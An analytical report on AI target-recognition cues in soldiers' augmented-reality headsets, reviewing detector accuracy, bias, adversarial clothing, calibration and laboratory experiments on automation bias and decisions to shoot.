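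Even within one city, a detector may miss some groups more than others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and in which precision in low light was 2.8 percent lower for people with darker skin. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews one study in which detectors missed women slightly more often than men and another that found no effect of sex. Much of this research used detectors that are now old.

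A driverless car endangers every pedestrian it fails to detect, but a headset that misses a child endangers the child mainly if the soldier assumes an unmarked room is empty. A fighter who is harder to detect would benefit.

Residents have more reason to worry about false "armed" markers, and these studies did not measure whether some groups would get more of them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could not compare false boxes by group, because a false box in their test has no person in it. A false weapon label can be attached to a real person, so testers could compare those errors by group. They could photograph men, women and children of different skin tones carrying the same brooms, phones and crutches, and count how often each group is marked as armed. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a military detector.

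### Finding a weapon in someone's hands

Weapon detectors for security cameras can score well. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a precision of 94.3 percent and a recall of 90.2 percent on 2,191 images not used in training. About one detection in 18 was wrong, and the detector missed about one weapon in ten.

The software's precision would be lower on a street than in this test, because weapons were far more common in the test images than they are on almost any street. About four in five of the images contained a weapon, and only 444 did not.

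Weapons that look small in the image are harder to detect. The detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), trained on only about 400 images, had an AP of 0.497 for guns that looked medium-sized and 0.209 for those that looked small. "Small" in this kind of scoring usually means less than about 1,000 pixels in area. On the thermal camera from the earlier example, a rifle 90 centimetres long and 40 metres away would be about 20 pixels long and one pixel thick. More training images would probably raise both scores, but the rifle would still cover only about 20 pixels.

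The researchers also tried their detector on a person holding a mobile phone and one holding an infrared thermometer. This is the right kind of test for a headset, but two objects are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A useful test would include hundreds of objects, chosen to match what people carry in the city where the headset would be used. According to *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), public weapon datasets contain mostly guns and knives and poorly represent public places in India.

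### Telling one side's uniform from another's

There appears to be no public test in which software had to sort soldiers by the army they belonged to. Armies may have run such tests in secret.

The public data would not support a good test of the recognition software. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026) found no public military video in which obstacles often hide the soldiers, so it used staged footage, some of it from films. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used a set of military drone images and noted that the set lacks the variety of real situations. Images taken from above are also a poor guide to what a rifleman sees across a street.

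The nearest comparison to soldiers in uniform is camouflaged vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected 303 photographs of them. The vehicles remained clearly visible under branches and netting, and software could generally be expected to find them. Telling similar types apart was harder, because the camouflage hid the details that distinguish them. Uniforms are likely to be even harder to tell apart, because both sides may wear similar patterns and the only difference may be an armband that is dirty, turned away from the camera or worn by the wrong side.

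Some markings are easier for software to recognize because people designed them to be seen. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows an ordinary detector picking out Red Cross symbols on the tents and trucks of a field hospital. It also considers recognizing signs of surrender and fighters too wounded to keep fighting, and rates all of these tasks as ranging from easy to difficult. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests training a model to distinguish fighters from everyone else, but reports no test results.

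### Judging hostile intent

The most direct attempt was a DARPA programme meant to detect hostile forces in cities before any US troops came near them, by finding "the subtle differences between hostile and innocent people," according to DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*. The programme's manager said in an interview in Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019) that four teams began the first phase in 2019.

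Route Fifty (2020) reported that DARPA wanted ideas for actions an unmanned vehicle could take to provoke a response, such as asking someone to turn around, and for the responses its sensors should look for. A person who ignored the request might look more suspicious even if he were deaf, frightened or unable to understand the language, and a fighter could turn around when asked. DARPA does not appear to have published any results.

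Other researchers have replaced intent with something a camera can record. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) describes a robot whose operator wore a head-mounted display. The software drew a red box around anyone with a gun and displayed a percentage, which the researchers called the probability that the person was a terrorist. They had defined a probable terrorist as a person with a gun, so the percentage could only reflect how much the image looked like a person with a gun, and an armed man guarding his family's flat from looters would get a high one.

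Tests on video usually measure whether the software can detect violence. *Analysis of Real-Time Hostile Activitiy Detection from Spatiotemporal Features* (2023) used 350 short acted clips, 230 of them violent. The non-violent clips include gestures that resemble attacks. *Live-E2T* (2025) tested threat monitoring on 120 videos after removing those of poor quality, which most resemble helmet-camera footage. The benchmark *A³Bench* (2026) covers reasoning about aggressive interactions between people.

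High scores on these tests would show that software can recognise a fight, which a soldier can usually do himself. He wants to know whether the man walking towards him is going to start a fight.

### Confidence scores that mislead

A detector is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often breaks down when the images a detector sees differ from its training data. The scores may become too high or too low, and the error may vary with object size or class. A soldier who learned on a training range that boxes scored above 0.9 were nearly always right could be badly misled abroad.

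*Generalized Diffusion Detector* reports an average calibration error of 8.7 percent on Cityscapes, which it presents as an improvement. The error could be much larger for some kinds of object, such as distant people in doorways.

If engineers have labelled images from the new place, they can use them to recalibrate the scores. This makes the scores a better guide to how often the detector is right, without improving the detector itself. In one of the studies that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* compares, recalibration improved the confidence scores on images with fog, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. A headset in that condition would correctly show low confidence, which is useful, but the soldier would still have to find the gunman himself.

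An ordinary detector scores only the boxes it draws, so it can't tell a soldier outside a bedroom how likely the room is to be empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to turn these scores into a probability that a region was clear. For regions of one fixed size, recalibration reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.002. The error returned to roughly its original level when the region size changed, as the size of a doorway in the image does when a soldier walks towards it.

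### Models small enough to carry

A soldier's computer has to run a fairly small model, which misses more people than a large one, especially when the confidence threshold is high. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested two versions of the same detector, the light YOLOv12-S and the much larger YOLOv12-X. At a threshold of 0.25, the smaller model missed 20 percent of pedestrians and the larger one missed 19 percent, so the extra computing power brought little benefit. At 0.75, they missed 62 and 51 percent. The smaller model often found the person but gave the box a low score, so a strict threshold removed it.

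Good design can recover some of the loss. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) describes a small detector for partly hidden people in crowds and claims that it closes the gap with models that need several times as much computing. The experiments ran on a desktop graphics card. No public test seems to have measured person detection on hardware that a soldier could wear for a day.

The gap was wider for general-purpose models that can describe a picture in words. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), three of the leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 55 and 65 percent on one set of target-recognition images. Most of the small open models, which users can run on their own computers, scored between about 30 and 50 percent. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in that test, so the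 scores are out of date.

### Clothing and tricks that defeat detectors

An enemy will try to avoid detection by the software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested clothes printed with patterns designed to stop a detector from recognising the wearer. In a digital test with computer-generated people, the detector's average precision (AP) was 88.5 percent when the clothes had a random pattern and 0.03 percent when they had the designed one. The AP of a version trained to resist attacks fell from 93.7 to 6.0 percent.

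The team then made a real shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning around in them. The unprotected detector failed to draw a proper box around the wearer in 96 percent of the images. Nine versions of the detector with different defences each failed in more than 64 percent.

Some of the test conditions made it easier for the clothes to work. The experiment used only two wearers and a detector design from 2015, and the researchers tested the clothes on the same models they had designed them to evade. A fighter would not normally know which model a headset runs, though his side could find out by capturing a headset.

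*AdvTiles* (2026), by a team that includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, reports that patterns resembling ordinary camouflage had an average success rate of 86.2 percent against several detectors. The team also made clothing with the patterns and says it worked from various distances and angles. Distance can seriously limit smaller patterns. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed squares 24 centimetres across and found them most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, a range at which a soldier hardly needs the display to notice someone.

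People can also defeat a detector without special equipment. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Eight US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a DARPA system to train it to detect people. On the seventh day they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded because they didn't look like the walking people it had learned to recognise. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of himself.

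There seem to be no published figures for decoys, such as a dummy at a window, against person detectors.

All these tricks work much less well on people than on the software. Anyone watching would have noticed the somersaulting Marines, and boldly patterned trousers may even make a man easier to spot. So the tricks are most dangerous to soldiers who have stopped looking for the enemy themselves.

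### Improvement and retraining

Supporters of these systems can reply that such results quickly go out of date. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the Marines' success did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. An army could also collect images in the city where it is fighting and retrain the software within days.

Retraining on different images is a good remedy for some failures. In the Lagos experiment, the detector trained on CityPersons scored 0.29 higher than the one trained on KITTI, which shows how much the choice of training images can matter. New images need not be expensive. The Indian researchers who found public weapon datasets unsuitable made their own dataset of blunt weapons by filming 15 scenes with a smartphone. Retraining could probably correct a bias towards tall people and help a detector recognise crouching figures, local clothes and the tools that local builders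 carry.

Extra training can also have side effects. After Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave YOLOv12-S extra training on pedestrians, hiding the pedestrians' ankles and knees raised its miss rate less than before. But at a threshold of 0.25, it missed 23 percent of all pedestrians, up from 20 percent. Engineers would need to choose the threshold again after each update and test it on labelled local images, which a unit in battle may not have the time or people to do.

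An enemy can also adapt. After six days of training, the Marines found several ways past the system in one day. Developers could add examples of somersaults and cardboard boxes to the next training set, but the Marines would then try other methods.

More training would do little to help the software detect a rifle that appears one pixel thick or a man behind a wardrobe. Detecting them would require a better camera or a view from another position.

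Retraining would help least with judging a person's legal status. To train a model to recognise fighters, somebody has to label each person in the images correctly, and after a battle nobody may know whether a man who ran away was a fighter or a resident. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) lists ways in which a fighter can pass for a civilian, including wearing no uniform, hiding his weapons and travelling with a child. If he does this well, he will look like a civilian in a photograph. Similarly, retraining a detector to find phones would not help it tell whom a woman at a window is calling.

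## Laboratory experiments on search and navigation with imperfect cues

A soldier could use error-prone software fairly safely if he noticed its mistakes in time. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether people notice such mistakes. They hide targets in a picture or a room, give participants a cue that points to some of them, and often make the cue wrong on purpose. Nobody can count every miss and false alarm after a battle, but the researchers can do so in these experiments because they know where everything is.

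### Attentional tunnelling

The US Army paid for some of the early experiments. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, eight of them from the military, search for tanks, soldiers and land mines hidden in hilly terrain, which was shown on screens covering 270 degrees around them. Glasses tracked each participant's head and simulated a helmet display. For half the targets, the display showed an arrow pointing towards the target, and the arrow turned into an aiming mark once the target was in view. The participants also monitored a second task on the display.

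Sometimes the scene also contained a nuclear device. The experimenters had told the participants that reporting it took priority over the other targets, but the participants did not expect to see one.

Participants found the expected targets more often than the nuclear device, even though the device mattered more. The arrows helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from the device. This is attentional tunnelling, in which a marker or display holds a person's attention and the person misses other things in view.

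The arrow could cause this even when it was correct. On a city street, a correct box around a rifleman on the second floor could keep a soldier from seeing a man with a grenade in the doorway below, yet a test of the software alone would count that box as a success.

Participants noticed the unexpected device more often when the symbols shifted with head movement to stay lined up with the real target than when they stayed in the middle of the view. Participants also detected marked targets faster when both eyes could see the symbols, possibly because the symbols then looked brighter.

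Similar problems occur in medicine, where conspicuous marks from diagnostic software can draw a doctor's attention away from other important parts of an image. Target recognition displays typically use opaque coloured boxes, which are also hard to ignore. Changing the marker's appearance had little effect in a virtual-reality shooting task with simulated AiTR, so a subtler marker may not solve the problem.

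More recent experiments have repeated the search for an unexpected, important target on a desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality. Cues again made searches more efficient but also led people to follow wrong markers. The evidence of attentional tunnelling was weaker, only a trend, so the size of the effect probably depends heavily on the task.

### Searching while finding the way

A soldier crossing a city has to navigate and watch for threats at the same time. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, had 16 military personnel look for camouflaged targets while doing a terrain association task, working out a location by matching the visible ground to a map. Half of them steered themselves through the simulated terrain. The experimenters also varied the detail of the scenery and the reliability of the cue to see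 how these affected attention and trust.

In a dissertation on the same questions, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) again found that cues helped with expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The strength of this attentional tunnelling depended on how reliable the cue was.

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research and concludes that people depend less on automation as it becomes less reliable, though they notice its false alarms more readily than its misses. Improving a headset's software could make soldiers less likely to catch its remaining mistakes, because people who have seen fewer cues fail have less reason to keep looking elsewhere. The improvement may still be worthwhile, since there would be fewer mistakes to catch.

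Pilots have long had to navigate and keep a lookout at the same time. An aircraft's head-up display projects flight information onto glass in front of the pilot, and some of its symbols lie directly over the things they represent, such as the edges of a runway. Warden and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of studies of these displays, which found that such symbols helped pilots but made them worse at detecting outside events that the display did not show. For a landing pilot, such an event could be another aircraft on the runway.

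A squad's display might mark the planned route with a line over the street. The line would help a soldier find the right archway, but he might be slower to notice that someone had just blocked it, and he might not notice if the line was wrong. Warden and colleagues describe a headset experiment by Mifsud and others on guidance lines for troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The participants often failed to detect errors in the direction the headset gave them.

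### Headsets and hand-held screens

An army could show the same cues on a hand-held screen, which would be cheaper and would leave the soldier's view clear. But he would have to look down, and his eyes would have to refocus between the screen and the street. Refocusing can take up to four seconds, according to a 1972 estimate that Yeh and colleagues cite in their 1998 report.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet display with a hand-held one in two experiments. Participants looked for hidden targets while also monitoring information on the display. When the display was fairly empty, the helmet version was better for finding cued targets, even if the cue gave only a rough position, but it had no benefit for uncued targets.

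When the experimenters added information unrelated to the task, people with the helmet display became worse at finding targets than people with the hand-held one. The disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect. This is a problem for companies that want to put maps, messages, drone video and target markers in one eyepiece. Each feature may be useful on its own, but together they can keep a soldier from seeing a man at a window.

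In Yeh and Wickens's work, as Warden and colleagues describe it, soldiers received cues to possible enemies on either a hand-held display or a headset, and the cues were right about 85 percent of the time. The headset's arrow helped soldiers more than the hand-held display did when it was right, but it did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target. Cues in the headset also made soldiers less likely to detect higher-priority threats that had no cue.

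This is compatible with the 1998 experiment, in which symbols aligned with the real world reduced tunnelling, because that experiment compared two helmet displays, while the later work compared a helmet display with a hand-held one. A soldier who sees a cue on a hand-held screen has to look up and find the place himself, so he may see more of the street as he looks for it.

Some headsets also make search harder by narrowing the view. In a 1994 experiment by Hettinger, Nelson and Haas, which Yeh and colleagues summarise, pairs of people tried to spot each other's simulated aircraft. One person in each pair wore an opaque headset with a 60-degree field of view, and the other looked at images on the inside of a dome. People using the dome detected more aircraft, and faster.

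Cues can also be tactile. In work for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen and Terrence simulated a vehicle gunner who also operated robots and received imperfect AiTR cues by touch as well as by sight. A vibration on the left shoulder does not clutter the display, but it cannot indicate one window out of 32.

### Wrong arrows in a room full of blocks

Warden and colleagues tested wrong cues with a HoloLens 2, a version of the commercial headset from which Microsoft developed IVAS. They seated each of 56 psychology students in front of 48 objects, spread across a half-circle on shelves, tables and the floor. Each object was made of five coloured toy blocks, and many of the objects looked alike. In each search, the student had five seconds to study a picture of one object, then had to find it in the room.

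Each student did 12 searches without help and 12 with each of three cues. A green arrow pointed to the object and turned into a circle when the student looked at it. A small map showed the room from above, with a yellow box around the object. The third cue was an icon, a picture of the object that stayed on the display but did not show the object's location.

For half of the students, the cue was always right. The experimenters warned the others that it might be wrong, and it was wrong in 17 percent of their searches. In those searches the object was not in the room, and the arrow or map pointed to a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block to indicate that the object was absent.

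Without a cue, students were right 65 percent of the time. The arrow saved them about ten seconds per search. When it pointed to the right object, they were correct 89 percent of the time, but when it was wrong, only 13 percent. The results with the map were almost as bad when it was wrong. With the icon, students were correct in 80 percent of the ordinary searches and 43 percent of those in which the object was missing. (The paper also gives 57 percent for the last figure in one place, but this appears to be the error rate, since it goes on to say that about 60 percent of the answers were errors.)

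The table shows these percentages as numbers of errors in 120 searches, 100 with a correct cue and 20 with a wrong one, as in the experiment's design.

| Help given | Errors in 100 searches with a right cue | Errors in 20 searches with a wrong cue | Total errors in 120 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Icon | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| None | – | – | 42 |

The arrow was wrong in only a sixth of the searches, but those searches produced most of the errors in that row. The arrow still led to slightly fewer total errors than the icon, which makes it a sensible choice for many jobs, such as warehouse work, where someone who picks the wrong box can put it back. For a soldier, though, an error after a correct cue usually means overlooking or rejecting a real target, while an error after a wrong cue usually means accepting a false one. An army that considers shooting a resident much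 worse than missing a gunman might therefore prefer the icon.

Students in the other group, whose arrow was always right, were correct only 92 percent of the time. The experimenters had told them that the arrow was always right but had also asked them to check it. The students would have scored perfectly if they had followed the arrow without checking, so their errors came from the checks.

Each student received only two wrong cues of each type, so the 13 percent figure comes from 56 searches. About seven of those ended correctly, compared with about 24 of 56 for the icon. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but another group of students could easily produce percentages several points higher or lower.

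The comparison also favours the icon because a "wrong" icon still showed the object the student was supposed to find, and only the room had changed, whereas a "wrong" arrow pointed to the lookalike. The student could compare the picture with the lookalike and see the difference. A headset that displayed the wrong picture would not allow that check.

Some students would probably have picked the lookalike without any cue. Warden and colleagues estimate how common such mistakes are from the error rate in unaided searches, which they put at roughly 30 percent, and attribute most of the remaining errors with the arrow to automation bias. But that rate is an average for unaided searches, and a search is probably harder when the object is missing and a close copy is present. Automation bias may therefore explain somewhat less of the 87 percent error rate than they suggest.

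The search times support their explanation. Students who followed a wrong arrow took an average of 11 seconds, about as long as when the arrow was right. Those who overruled it took 41 seconds. Most students evidently did not check for long, and those who did needed far more time than a soldier in a doorway has.

### Why the most helpful cue did the most harm

Warden and colleagues explain the arrow's speed with a standard model of visual search. A person looks at one object after another and, on average, finds the right one halfway through:

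search time = a + n·T/2

Here n is the number of objects, T is the time to look at one object and reject it, and a is the time to confirm the right one and respond. With an arrow, the person looks at only one object, and the search time falls to a + T. In the experiment, T appeared to be about 0.4 seconds. With 48 objects, n·T/2 is 9.6 seconds, close to the ten seconds that the arrow saved.

At the same speed, a soldier searching the 32 windows across the street would need an average of 6.4 seconds to reach the one with a man in it, and more time to confirm what he saw. The soldier at the corner had only three seconds. Real windows may take more or less time to check than toy blocks, but the calculation shows why armies want the arrow despite its errors.

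In this model, the arrow also reduces checking. A student who followed it did not have to look at the other 47 objects, and the only check left was to compare the marked object with a remembered picture. The lookalike was similar enough to pass that quick comparison. A student with the icon had to examine many objects and could see the original during each comparison. Searching with the icon took about 15 seconds longer than with the arrow, and was also slower than searching without help, but students caught more of the lookalikes.

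Researchers call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. A system that helps people more when it is right also tends to do more damage when it is wrong, because they have stopped doing the work that would have let them catch the error.

An icon would help a squad find one particular van, since the software could show a photograph of it. It would help less with an unknown gunman, because no photograph of him exists. But a soldier already knows what a rifle looks like and does not have to remember a picture he saw for five seconds. He may therefore be better at rejecting a broom than the students were at rejecting a similar set of blocks, at least when he can see the broom clearly.

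Moving the cue from the middle of the display to a lower position made no overall difference to speed or accuracy, but students were more accurate with objects on the floor when the cue was lower. They found objects on the shelves and tables about two seconds faster than those on the floor. If soldiers also tend to search high places first, they would take longer to find someone at a cellar window.

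### False alarms and misses

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) examined how reliable a cue must be to be worth having. The 140 participants, 83 students and 57 paid online workers, used ordinary screens instead of headsets. They searched computer-generated pictures of grassland for tanks and clicked on each tank they found. A simulated recognition system marked objects by placing a tank icon above them.

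For one group, the system made only misses, so every icon was above a real tank but some tanks had no icon. For the other group, it made only false alarms, marking every tank and also some houses. Each group worked with six versions of its system, with reliability ranging from 25 to 100 percent. This figure was the cue reliability for the group with false alarms and the detection rate for the group with misses, whose icons were all correct.

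False alarms hurt performance much more. People whose system gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the other group, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. The tanks they missed had correct icons above them. Even a fairly small share of false alarms led them to miss more tanks than they had without help.

A system that missed tanks never made people worse at finding them, even when it put icons on only a quarter of the tanks. Monfort and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a system that missed as many as 70 percent of the targets still improved people's performance. The targets it found saved people some work, and it produced no false alarms.

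The two groups also reacted differently as their systems got worse. People who saw unmarked tanks searched for longer and reported more mental effort. People who saw marked houses spent less time on each picture. This second group also became more likely to accept a false icon and less likely to accept a correct one. Monfort and colleagues suspect that the clutter overwhelmed them and that they partly gave up.

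Distance made these effects stronger. When a tank or house was far away, participants could see less of it and were less able to check the icon. Monfort and colleagues suggest that if software is not reliable enough at long range, designers could have it mark only nearby targets and tell soldiers to search for distant ones themselves.

In the experiment, the level of reliability at which the aid started to help depended on the type of error, the distance, and whether the experimenters were measuring missed tanks, wrong clicks or search time. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* also reports very little consistency between the reliability levels needed for different outcomes. A contract that required only "85 percent reliability" would therefore be a poor guarantee of a useful headset.

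Participants' opinions of the system were also a poor guide to its effect on their performance. Their trust fell by similar amounts in both groups as reliability fell, although false alarms hurt performance much more. Neither group trusted the system more than they trusted themselves at any level of reliability, so people can say they distrust a system and still make more mistakes because of it. An army that relied on soldiers' satisfaction ratings could miss this problem.

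Part of the difference between the groups may come from how many tanks each group saw. Each set of nine pictures had 36 places for a tank or a marked house. At 25 percent reliability, the group with misses saw 36 tanks, nine of them marked, while the group with false alarms saw only nine tanks, along with 27 marked houses. People often miss things they rarely see, with or without a computer's help, so false icons may not have caused all of the extra misses. A cleaner test would add the marked houses while keeping the number of tanks the same.

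The findings still matter for setting a headset's threshold. If an unmarked gunman is much worse than a false marker, the rule described earlier favours a lenient threshold that marks almost anything suspicious. But the rule assumes that soldiers search equally well whatever the display shows. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, people with false markers searched less carefully and missed real targets, so a lenient threshold could cause more of the misses it was meant to prevent. They warn that soldiers who can adjust the threshold themselves may set it too leniently, and they recommend limits on the adjustment, training, or both.

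The result does not show that misses would be harmless in a city. The participants had completed a tutorial on a system that missed tanks, had no time limit, and had an unobstructed view of every tank, so they could make up for a missing icon by looking longer. A soldier with three seconds at a corner cannot do that. Monfort and colleagues say that misses might become the greater problem in a harder search.

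### From the laboratory to a street

Experiments with different displays, targets and participants provide fairly good evidence that cues help people find what the cues point to, and that people often accept false ones. The size of the effect in combat is much less certain. The 87 percent error rate with wrong markers came from students in a room full of toy blocks, and the rate for soldiers may differ.

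Monfort and colleagues used civilians, who lack soldiers' training, because clicking on tanks required no military experience. They acknowledge that soldiers in combat would be more motivated, but point out that motivation does not prevent lapses over a long period of watching. In the 1998 experiment, military participants remembered target positions more accurately than civilians did. With only eight people in each group, though, the experiment could not reliably detect small differences in how prone the two groups were to tunnelling.

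Danger could make soldiers check more or less than students do in the laboratory. A student loses nothing by picking the wrong block, while a soldier who knows that a resident may die has a better reason to check. But he may also die if he checks for too long. Fear tends to narrow attention, which would probably make tunnelling worse. Experiments with simulated and live fire come closer to the soldier's choice, though they cannot reproduce the threat of death.

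Most of the searches also used still scenes. In the street, a man who steps into a doorway may catch a soldier's eye even if the soldier is attending to a marker elsewhere. A still figure in a dark room would have no movement to draw attention, and soldiers also have to notice movement while moving themselves.

The error rates were also artificial. Warden and colleagues' cue was right five times out of six, and most of their searches had a target in the room. In the invented district described earlier, with ten fighters among a thousand people, only 31 percent of the headset's markers were right, and a soldier might look at hundreds of windows before he saw a fighter. He could become so used to false markers that he dismissed a correct one. We can learn little about that situation from experiments with a cue that was 83 or 85 percent reliable. Monfort and colleagues' lowest settings come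 closer, but every participant spent minutes on them rather than weeks.

Experimenters also choose where the errors occur. Monfort and colleagues put false icons on houses, which participants could recognise at close range. Real software makes many errors in dim doorways and at long range, where the soldier also sees badly. Warden and colleagues' lookalikes were closer to this, because they chose objects that a recognition system might confuse. But they spaced the objects so that the arrow would not appear to point at the wrong one, whereas a headset with a small registration error might mark the next window.

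A soldier would have months to learn which errors a headset tends to make, whereas Warden and colleagues' students had 12 searches with each cue and received no feedback. He might learn, for instance, that the software often mistakes brooms for rifles, but only if someone told him which markers had been wrong, and on patrol he would seldom find out.

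## Experiments on decisions to shoot

Army psychologist John Graybeal found that cues greatly helped soldiers search a scene, though cues that pointed slightly to one side of the threat helped less. But a soldier who quickly finds every figure in a street can still be wrong about which ones to shoot.

Far fewer experiments have let people shoot while using an aid. Most of these aids recognise friends by the transmitters they carry, whereas AiTR relies on camera images.

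### Live fire with a friend-or-foe device

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (Kogler, 2003) describes the most realistic experiment, conducted on a US Army rifle range in 2002. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, ten silhouettes had an enemy camouflage pattern and five had the standard American one. Each stayed up for three or four seconds, or until it was hit. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and to avoid shooting friends.

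A switch on the rifle simulated a coded laser query to the target. The soldier then heard either "friend", repeated three times, or "unknown". One version of the device recognised all five friends. The other recognised only three and answered "unknown" for the other two, as it did for the ten enemies. Kogler called this second version 60 percent reliable, but that figure was the share of friends it recognised. It was always right when it announced a friend. The soldiers knew before each run which version they had.

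They also wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, with the darkest giving a light level close to dusk. Every soldier fired in all nine combinations. The percentages below come from Kogler's counts for each soldier.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no device | Friends shot, 60% device | Friends shot, perfect device | Enemies missed, no device | Enemies missed, 60% device | Enemies missed, perfect device |
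|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 15% | 0% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% | 0% | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| 2% | 68% | 28% | 0% | 14% | 12% | 10% |

"Missed" here means that the soldier did not engage the enemy silhouette. Friendly fire fell without a significant change in the miss rates.

The imperfect device cut friendly fire by around half or more at every light level, but its advantage over no device was statistically significant only with the darkest goggles. Only twelve soldiers took part, and their results varied widely. With clear goggles and no device, two soldiers shot all five friends and four shot none. One of those two shot only one friend with the darkest goggles.

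Poor vision made the soldiers rely more on the device. After each run, they estimated how much of their decision had rested on their own eyes. With the imperfect device, the average fell from 60 percent with clear goggles to 42 and then 23 percent as the goggles got darker. With the perfect device, it fell from 48 to 33 to 12 percent. The difference between the devices was not significant, so soldiers wearing the darkest goggles relied heavily even on a device that they knew would fail to recognise two friends in five.

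Kogler blames this reliance for the friendly fire that remained with the darkest goggles, arguing that soldiers heard "unknown" and fired. His data suggest that reliance may have had less effect than he claims. Nobody using the imperfect device shot more than two friends in a run, and nobody using the perfect one ever shot a figure it had called a friend. If all the mistaken shots hit the two friends the imperfect device failed to recognise, soldiers shot 38, 50 and 71 percent of those friends, from the clearest goggles to the darkest. Without a device, they shot 33, 37 and 68 percent of all friends. The device would then have protected the friends it recognised and left the others in about as much danger as before, or slightly more.

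Some extra willingness to fire after an "unknown" response was reasonable, because ten of every twelve figures that produced it were enemies. The same practice would be terrible in an apartment building, where residents carry no transmitters and nearly everyone would be identified as "unknown".

The device also delayed soldiers less than Kogler expected. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with a device and 3.4 without one, apparently because the answer helped them decide faster. Soldiers have time to query a target on a range where it stays up for three seconds or more, but they do not have 1.9 seconds just after coming through a bedroom door.

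A headset marker also differs from this device in that it can appear before the soldier has looked at the person. Kogler's soldiers found a figure first and then used the device to ask about it.

### When friendly positions arrive late

Displays that show teammates' positions, as IVAS already did, are closer to the aids tested in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). The 24 participants played an infantry soldier in a simulated environment and had to shoot only enemies. They played once without an aid, once with a rifle light that came on when they aimed at a friend, and once with a hand-held map of friendly positions.

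Both aids reduced friendly fire and slightly raised the share of enemies shot, and neither was clearly better. Participants leaned towards holding fire when they had no aid or only the light. With the map they leaned towards firing, and they may have been treating any figure without a friendly symbol as an enemy.

In a second experiment, with another 24 participants, the map ran ten seconds behind. Friendly fire went up significantly, probably because a friend who had moved on appeared where the map showed nobody. The share of enemies shot did not change much. Knowing about the delay made no difference.

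This complicates the case for showing friendly positions, otherwise the safest function that headset makers advertise. Showing them helps only while they are current, and weak radio links inside a building can easily delay the updates.

### How often people err without help

Soldiers without an aid are the baseline for judging a headset, and they make many mistakes. In Kogler's experiment, soldiers with clear goggles and no device shot one in three friendly targets on a range where nobody was shooting back.

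Other tasks produce much lower rates. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) sent students with infrared guns through one floor of a building, where nine research assistants waited in separate zones. Assistants wearing hats were enemies and the rest were friends. All of them pointed a gun at the student and fired after about a second. The experimenters varied the share of enemies, and the students walked the course four times in each condition.

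| Share of people who were enemies | Friends shot |
|---|---|
| 11% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 89% | 23.5% |

The results come from seven students, all of whom fired at every enemy. In the last condition each student met only four friends, so one mistake changed a student's error rate by 25 percentage points. Still, the pattern fits a well-known laboratory finding that people who press a button repeatedly find it hard to stop when a rare signal means they shouldn't press it. Wilson and colleagues argue that firing becomes automatic in the same way, so the shooter may recognise a friend too late to hold back.

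Each student met 32 friends when enemies were rare and four when they were common. At the error rates measured, that works out to about one friend shot per student in either case. A squad in a crowded district could therefore have a very low error rate per person encountered and still shoot as many bystanders as a squad in a street held almost entirely by fighters.

Where fighters are common, a larger share of a headset's markers are right, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but soldiers are probably least reliable at holding their fire. A long run of correct markers might create the same habit of firing, but the experiment didn't test this because the students had no markers.

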